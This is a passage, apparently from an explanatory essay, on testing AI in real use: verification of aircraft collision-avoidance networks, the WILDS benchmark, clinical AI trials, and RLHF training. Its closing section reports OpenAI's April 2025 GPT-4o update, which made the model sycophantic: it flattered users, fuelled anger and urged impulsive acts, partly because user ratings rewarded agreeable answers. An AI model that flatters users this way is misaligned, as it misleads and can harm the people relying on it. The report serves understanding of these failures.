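| Raise $y$, and $f_1$ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $f_1$ is not $\max(0, b_1)$ |
| Raise $b_1$ to match | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_1$ is not $x$ |
| Raise $x$ to match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b_2$ is not $-x$ |
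| Lower $b_2$ to match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The second unit needs no repair, because $\max(0, -0.5)$ is zero. The algorithm has found a violation at $x = 0.5$ without splitting anything.

Now suppose the requirement is that $y$ stays below 1.5, and let $x$ range from −1 to 1. Based on the limits alone, each unit could pass on anything from 0 to 1, so $y$ could be as high as 2 and a violation isn't ruled out. We can rule it out by splitting the first unit into two cases, on and off. If it is on, $x$ is at least 0, so $b_2$ is at most 0, the second unit passes on zero, and $y$ is at most 1. If it is off, $x$ is at most 0, only the second unit passes anything on, and $y$ is again at most 1. The requirement therefore holds. Splitting the first unit also determined what the second unit does, so we checked two cases instead of the four combinations in the obvious approach.

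### Proofs, failures and running times

Katz and colleagues checked properties 1 to 4 on many of the networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Each reported time is the total over the networks that gave that result.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
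| 2. Same kind of encounter: "clear" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Proved | 50 hours |
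| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Ran out of time | |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder, last advisory "weak right": "strong left" | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The two violations had different causes. The requirement in property 2 was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the last advisory, so a turn can still score better than "clear" when the intruder is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable. The violation of property 8 was a fault in the network, whose advisory differed from the table's, and the team planned to retrain it. Simulations had already revealed that discrepancy, so it is weak evidence that verification finds faults that testing misses. The proofs are a stronger case for Reluplex,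 because no number of simulations could have supplied them.

The proofs are also limited because Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which is fast but rounds numbers. The team measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, which is whether the advisory stays the same when an input changes slightly. At one of the five points they tried, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in any input could not alter the advisory, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Proofs about wide ranges of inputs therefore take much longer than proofs about inputs close to a single point.

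Ten hand-written properties cover only some of what the networks do. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a way to generate more. Experts on the system, who did not have to write any formulas, supplied important values for each input, and the researchers combined these into about 2.7 million encounters. An algorithm grouped nearby encounters that had the same correct advisory, and Reluplex checked whether the network gave that advisory everywhere in the group's region. The researchers proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong advisories. The system's developers confirmed the counterexamples that the analysis produced.

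### From single advisories to whole encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the 2017 properties "only sanity checks". Aircraft may still collide even if the advisory is sensible at each moment. Property 3, for example, covers two aircraft flying towards each other, 1,800 feet or less apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They meet in under a second, too soon for a turn of 3° per second to help.

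An aviation engineer requires that the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their method starts with a set of possible positions and uses a verifier such as Reluplex to find the advisories that the networks might give anywhere in the set. It then calculates where the aircraft could be after following any of those advisories, given limits on how sharply each can turn or accelerate, and repeats this as the encounter unfolds. The method deliberately overestimates where the aircraft could be, so if the overestimate contains no near-collision, the real system can't have one either, as long as the aircraft stay within the assumed limits.

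Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems inspired by early versions of it, one that gives climb and descent advisories and one that gives turn advisories. The vertical system's neural networks compressed a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB and chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. That score doesn't show whether the other 5.1% of advisories are dangerous, but the new method can check this. The researchers used it to prove both systems safe under the assumed limits, and it can also account for slow pilots and inaccurate sensors. When they allowed more violent manoeuvres, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

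These results answer the engineers' question much better than the ten properties did, but for simpler systems. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, and the analysis of the vertical system assumes an intruder in level flight. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest their method as a route to certification. A regulator would presumably want the proof as part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), along with evidence that real aircraft stay within the limits.

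### Marabou and the verification competition

Other researchers worked on making verifiers faster and more general. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, can split its work across several processors and handles any activation function made of straight-line pieces, according to *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020). Yang and colleagues report that their method, which computes the exact set of outputs a network can produce, was considerably faster than both Reluplex and Marabou. They tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which had become a standard test case.

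Since 2020, researchers have also held an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which makes sense because the purpose of verification is certainty.

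Eight teams submitted tools to the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025, and eleven did in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years. It mainly uses graphics processors to compute upper and lower limits on each layer's values, and splits the problem when these limits are too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. It beat tools that other groups had developed over several years. If verifiers can now be built this quickly, properties worth verifying may be the scarcer contribution.

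A ranking is of limited use to an engineer choosing a tool. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter, analyses earlier results and finds that the best verifiers complement one another. In one category of the 2022 competition, two competitive tools each solved many tasks that the other could not. An engineer who needs to verify an important property would do better to run several verifiers.

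### What size of network can be verified?

Competition entries show what researchers are attempting. The following sizes come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks entered in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
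| VGGNet-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. In the VGGNet-16 tasks, the changes to the image range from one pixel to every pixel, and a proof about one pixel is a far weaker result than a proof about every head-on encounter between two aircraft. The competition also had VGGNet-16 tasks in 2025, so the largest network did not get bigger in 2026.

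Verification tools can handle networks with a few million parameters when the property covers only small changes to individual images. The CIFAR-100 tasks exclude images that a basic method could already verify, to make the test harder. An aviation engineer would want properties that cover a wide range of input values, and the networks tested on those are mostly much smaller, with few inputs. Some generative networks in this group have tens of millions of parameters, but they also have only five inputs.

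Architecture also matters. To make the Vision Transformers tractable, the α,β-CROWN team cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component. The resulting models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Large language models use related architectures with billions of parameters, far more than any model in the competition.

### What a benchmark loses without its user

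The 2026 competition still included ACAS Xu, with 186 tasks and a total time limit of six hours, an average of just under two minutes per task. In 2017, property 6 alone took 50 hours.

The total of 186 tasks matches running properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Katz and colleagues had exempted nine networks from property 2 and three each from properties 3 and 4, which would leave 171 tasks. The extra 15 apparently test properties on networks to which the engineers never meant them to apply. The tasks based on property 2 also remain, so a tool can still earn points by finding behaviour that the designers decided was acceptable.

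None of this matters much for comparing solvers. A query is equally hard whether or not anybody needs the answer, and a shared set of small networks makes it easy to detect errors in new tools. But a high score is not itself progress towards certifying an aircraft, because the benchmark is a proxy task, a measurable substitute for that goal.

Researchers also adapt applications to suit the tools. One 2026 benchmark comes from database indexes that use a tree of small networks. Verifiers could not conveniently handle the switch between networks, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. Another concerns power grids, and its proposers acknowledge that their changes to electricity demand don't exactly match physical laws. Some of these compromises may become unnecessary, because in 2026 the competition introduced a new property-writing language that, unlike the old one, can describe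 several networks at once.

The competition's participants vote on which benchmarks to include in the main track, so the people who build verifiers largely choose their own tests, though users can also propose problems. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, with the stated aim of strengthening ties between the aerospace industry and verification researchers. Some of the properties to be verified are ones an engineer would recognise, such as the requirement that the prediction fall within an expected range when the sensor readings do.

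Kaulen entered a deliberately simple verifier in 2026, partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good tools. Methods researchers have reason to discard such a benchmark, although the user who supplied it wanted the research to make verification easy.

A benchmark can also gain a use its creators did not plan. Rolnick and colleagues give the example of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that came out of work on biodiversity. It is now a popular test of learning from data in which a few categories are common and most are rare. Researchers can use it this way without involving many ecologists, because the photographs still have the imbalance that makes the problem hard.

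### WILDS

Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced WILDS in 2021 as an attempt to keep users' problems in a general benchmark. It contains ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. One tests whether a model can find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data, much like the test that exposed the pneumonia detectors' weakness. Another tests models on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations.

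The team included people who work on the applications, such as Sara Beery, who studies wildlife monitoring and co-wrote the paper by Rolnick and colleagues. Knowledge of the application influenced the test data and the scoring. For the wildlife photographs, the main score gives every species equal weight, because a model could otherwise do well by recognising common animals and missing rare ones. For satellite images, the score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

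Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training data, with methods designed for distribution shift. One such method trains the model to form similar internal representations across hospitals or cameras, and another gives extra weight to the group with the highest error. On the tumour images, ordinary training reached about 93% accuracy at the hospitals in the training data and about 70% at the new one. The specialised methods did no better at the new hospital, and they did not close the gap across the benchmark. These methods had done well on artificial shifts, such as handwritten digits with altered colours, but their developers learned from WILDS that this success did not carry over to the shifts in the benchmark.

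A 2022 follow-up by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data from the new settings, which users can often collect cheaply. Methods that used this data still often failed to beat ordinary training. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues had more success the same year with a model already trained on a very large collection of captioned images. They adapted it to each task and then averaged its weights from before and after, which improved results on both the wildlife and satellite data. The method that did well on these application-driven tests was a general one, not specific to wildlife or satellites.

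Rolnick and colleagues consider benchmarks like WILDS extremely useful but argue that no fixed set can represent every real use. A conservation group that installs cameras in a new forest still has to label some of its own photographs to find out how well a model works there.

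## Testing methods where they will be used: evidence from clinics

A hospital needs to know more than a model's accuracy on local data, because the model is only one part of how the hospital treats patients. A retrospective test runs a model on existing records, so it can't show whether busy staff will produce usable inputs, whether the output will arrive before they decide, whether they will act on it, or whether patients will be healthier as a result.

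### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist. Google developed a deep-learning system to read such photographs on the spot. On stored images, systems of this kind had already flagged more than 90% of patients with disease that needed referral (sensitivity) and cleared more than 90% of those without it (specificity).

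Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched a deep learning system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, they found that poor lighting led to photographs the system could not grade, slow networks delayed the results, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

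An accuracy score usually leaves out the photographs that a system rejects without grading. Suppose a system detects 90% of the diseased eyes in the photographs it accepts, but rejects 20% of all photographs. If diseased and healthy eyes are equally likely to be rejected, it detects only $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of the diseased eyes that nurses photograph. The clinic must either photograph the rejected patients again or send them to a specialist, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

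Beede and colleagues' study relied on observation and interviews, so it could identify these problems but not measure their effect on patients' sight. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. Of the patients the system flagged, 79.2% had the disease, and of those it cleared, 95.5% did not. The corresponding figures for retina specialists who read the same images were 75.6% and 92.4%. In ordinary clinics, the system could evidently read photographs about as well as a specialist, but the researchers warned that any large programme would have to allow for local conditions and workflows.

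### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals later used.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The study did not test the effects of using the model. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At an alert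 threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those had sepsis. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

The two sets of results differed partly because sepsis was defined differently in each. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

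The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to be AUCs, in which case 53% is close to guessing. Like the pneumonia models that rated asthma as protective, this model had learned partly from what doctors did.

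Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that Epic's customers train on their own patients' data, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems.

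| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. This is mainly because sepsis is rare. If $p$ is the share of patients who develop it, the share of flagged patients who really do is

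$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

At Michigan, 4.1% of patients developed sepsis, and the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. Of 1,000 patients, 41 would develop sepsis, and the model would flag about 25 of them. It would also flag about 163 of the 959 others, so about 13% of its alerts would be correct.

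Hospitals also can't copy each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began before the model could produce a usable score.

Even the clinical definition depends on what doctors do, because it requires that they ordered cultures and antibiotics. It therefore excludes patients whose sepsis nobody noticed, although an alert would have helped them most. Neither the 2021 study nor the 2026 study measured whether alerts save lives.

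### Sepsis systems built with hospital staff

Clinicians and administrators at Duke University Hospital worked with data scientists on Sepsis Watch. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* explains that they designed the procedure for acting on the system's predictions while others were still developing the model. The researchers trained a neural network on 42,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would meet Duke's definition of sepsis within four hours. A web application displayed the emergency department's patients, and the model updated their risk every hour.

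*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the introduction of Sepsis Watch. According to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the system was running for 99.34% of a six-month pilot, and on an average day 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and seven more were at high risk. The review also reports that Sepsis Watch improved compliance with treatment guidelines, but the percentages it gives describe care before the hospital introduced the system. The pilot therefore showed that a hospital could run such a system reliably, but not that patients benefited.

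TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins with nurses and intensive-care doctors, has better evidence on outcomes. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after statistical adjustment. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which summarises the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points.

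Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, so the comparison was not randomised. Suppose they respond promptly to patients with textbook symptoms, of whom 10% die, and slowly to patients with confusing symptoms, of whom 15% die. Prompt confirmation would then appear to save five lives in every hundred even if it had no effect. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but only for those in the records. A heavy workload on the ward, for instance, could delay both the response to an alert and the rest of a patient's care.

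The study also compared quick with slow responses to TREWS, so it doesn't show how many patients would have died without the system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a simple rule that one of the hospitals had used before TREWS, which produced a pop-up whenever a patient met certain criteria for inflammation and organ failure. A trial that assigned some wards to TREWS and others to the old pop-up would have answered the more useful question of whether TREWS worked better.

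There is similar evidence for other sepsis systems. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a model called COMPOSER, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of its eleven studies examined a model's effects on care, not just its accuracy. One of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, provides good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group.

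### How clinicians changed AI Consult

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a large language model, which looks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's development and a study of nearly 40,000 visits. Its authors work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, and OpenAI funded the study.

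In the first version, officers had to press a button to ask for advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs in the background. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for moderate concerns, and it interrupts with a red alert for serious ones. Testing with staff led to many changes.

| Problem in use | Change |
|---|---|
| Advice arrived when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the officer had explained the plan | Check the notes whenever the officer finishes a section |
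| Dismissing one red alert triggered a check of unfinished notes, which produced another | Stop dismissals from triggering checks |
| Red alerts demanded more detailed patient histories than Penda's officers could realistically record | Make the threshold more lenient |
| Officers waited in case an alert was on its way | Show a green tick when there is no problem |
| Replies slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Rewrite the code, so that replies take under three seconds on average |

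The slow replies had not appeared in testing. Penda's team discovered them by following clinicians at work after the launch.

For the study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool and ran it silently for the rest to see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians with access were either not seeing the alerts or not acting on them.

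The tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a respiratory check for an infant who later died. The alerts were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their response rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

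Independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the coaching began, the reduction was 12.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.8% to 18.3%. The reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6.4% to 16.0%.

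These ratings probably overstate the tool's benefit somewhat. The doctors saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The doctors also agreed only modestly with each other about which visits contained errors. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about four in ten patients answered.

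### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial designed to measure the tool's effect on patients. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

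The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The groups were spread unevenly over the clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, where a figure below 1 favours the tool. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have prevented some failures or none.

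Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious, since many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover anyway. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

An expert panel found that clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, refers to this finding. Some patients surely benefited. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer an infant with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. But a few such cases among thousands of visits would hardly change the overall failure rate.

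The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases and partly followed it in 57.3%. Unlike in the 2025 study, they received no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect.

Earlier use of AI Consult may also explain the weak result. The trial began four days after the 2025 study period ended, in almost the same clinics, so some officers in the control group had probably used the tool already. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid mistakes before it alerted them. If those officers kept that habit, the control group would have performed better than clinicians who had never used the tool.

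### Local repairs and general methods

These trials mostly produced local repairs, which make one product work better in one setting, rather than general methods that people with other products can use.

Clinics can deal with dim rooms and slow networks one at a time, but *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the later Thai study, noted that there were still no validated solutions or standards for such problems. In *From Proof of Concept to Production*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng used the eye-screening study to describe a general problem, the difficulty of turning a successful demonstration into a working product. His description gave other researchers a reason to work on the problem but did not yet provide a method for solving it.

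Epic replaced its whole model with one that used decision trees, clinical definitions and training on local data. These techniques were all available in 2018, so the original model's failure was largely an ordinary bug. The research on it contributed more to methods of evaluation. One lesson is to test a model only on data from before clinicians suspect the disease. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) compares two ways to count a model's successes. Epic's model produces a score every 15 minutes. Researchers can check whether a patient's score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or whether each high score was followed by sepsis within a few hours. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only 2% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Both figures are correct, but a nurse who has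 to respond to each alert needs the second. Other hospitals can apply these lessons to any model that monitors patients continuously.

The workflows of Sepsis Watch and TREWS fit particular hospitals, and even a prediction score can be hard to transfer to another hospital. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, describe trying to use TREWScore, a related system, in the Netherlands. They ran into differences in the patients it covered, the measurements it needed and the definition of the outcome.

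Penda's repairs were local too. Earlier research had found that clinicians follow automatic advice more often than advice they have to request, so Penda was applying a known principle when it removed the button. The trial did, however, expose a methodological gap. A tool for one disease can be judged by how well that disease is treated, but AI Consult comments on everything from coughs to high blood pressure. Agweyu and colleagues say the right main outcome for such a tool is still an open question.

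### How much does staff involvement explain?

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that clinicians' part in designing TREWS was probably a major reason it did better than Epic's original model. It acknowledges that the systems also differed in their training data, definitions of sepsis and support from hospitals. The studies also measured different things. The Michigan researchers measured how well Epic's model ranked patients, while Adams and colleagues compared deaths after quick and slow responses to alerts.

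The second version of Epic's sepsis model is evidence against giving staff involvement too much credit. The four health systems changed only the model that triggered the alerts, and predictions improved at all of them, so much of the original model's weakness was in the model itself. But someone still had to know, as clinicians do, that billing codes are a poor definition of sepsis and that an antibiotic order usually means a clinician already suspects infection.

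Penda provides the best evidence that involving staff matters, because the same clinicians used the tool before and after the coaching. After the coaching, they resolved more alerts and their error rates improved. But the coaching began as Penda was finishing technical repairs and clinicians were getting used to the tool, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. The coaching was also partly management pressure, which differs from asking clinicians to help design a tool and could lead them to accept bad advice along with good.

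Involving staff in developing a tool probably does more to get people to use it than to make its advice help patients. Clinicians helped revise AI Consult for months, but the randomised trial still found no clear reduction in treatment failure. None of these studies gave the same model to two groups of clinics and let staff in only one group reshape it, which would help measure the effect of involvement itself.

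## User feedback as a training signal

At Penda, people read clinicians' complaints about AI Consult and decided what to change. A company with millions of chatbot users can skip that step by recording which answers users like and training the model to produce similar ones. This is the most direct feedback loop in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making models act as people intend. It grew out of a method in which paid contractors, rather than users, judged the answers.

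### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text from the internet, not to follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other researchers had developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, then used it to train models to summarise text.

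Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models in the Playground, a web page for OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI notified these customers that it might train on their data, and it left out data from customers' finished products. For the very first models the contractors had to write the prompts, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. The training had three steps:

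1. About 40 contractors, called labellers, wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The language model answered more customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. A penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1 made it harder to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

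The reward model learns from pairs of answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Training minimises this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a labeller would choose $y_w$. The loss is high when the reward model gives a low probability to the choice the labeller made. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the other, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the pair contributes a loss of 0.13 to the average. If it scores 2 points less,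 the pair contributes 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no absolute meaning.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. People who had not labelled any training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of the labellers who produced its training data.

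Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language benchmarks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Even the model from step 1, which was trained without rankings, was preferred in about 70%. Public benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Customers had therefore improved the model by showing what people wanted to do with it, before anyone rated an answer.

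### Whose preferences?

Labellers judged the model's answers to customers' questions. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They could not see why a customer wanted an answer. Researchers at OpenAI wrote the labellers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The customers were an unusual group, since they came off a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to these people's preferences and not to human values in general.

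InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was an unintended effect of telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The model also went along with false premises. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions with false premises in the training data.

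### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025, OpenAI was also training its models on feedback from users, who could give any answer in ChatGPT a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such a rating contains less information than a ranking, because the user judges one answer without seeing an alternative. Researchers have developed methods for this kind of data. *InstructionCP* (2024) mentions one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which only needs each answer to be labeled desirable or undesirable.

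On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users when it should not have. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two accounts of the problem, says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first account as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

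OpenAI published two accounts of why an update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explains that it trains its models on several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

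The updated model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

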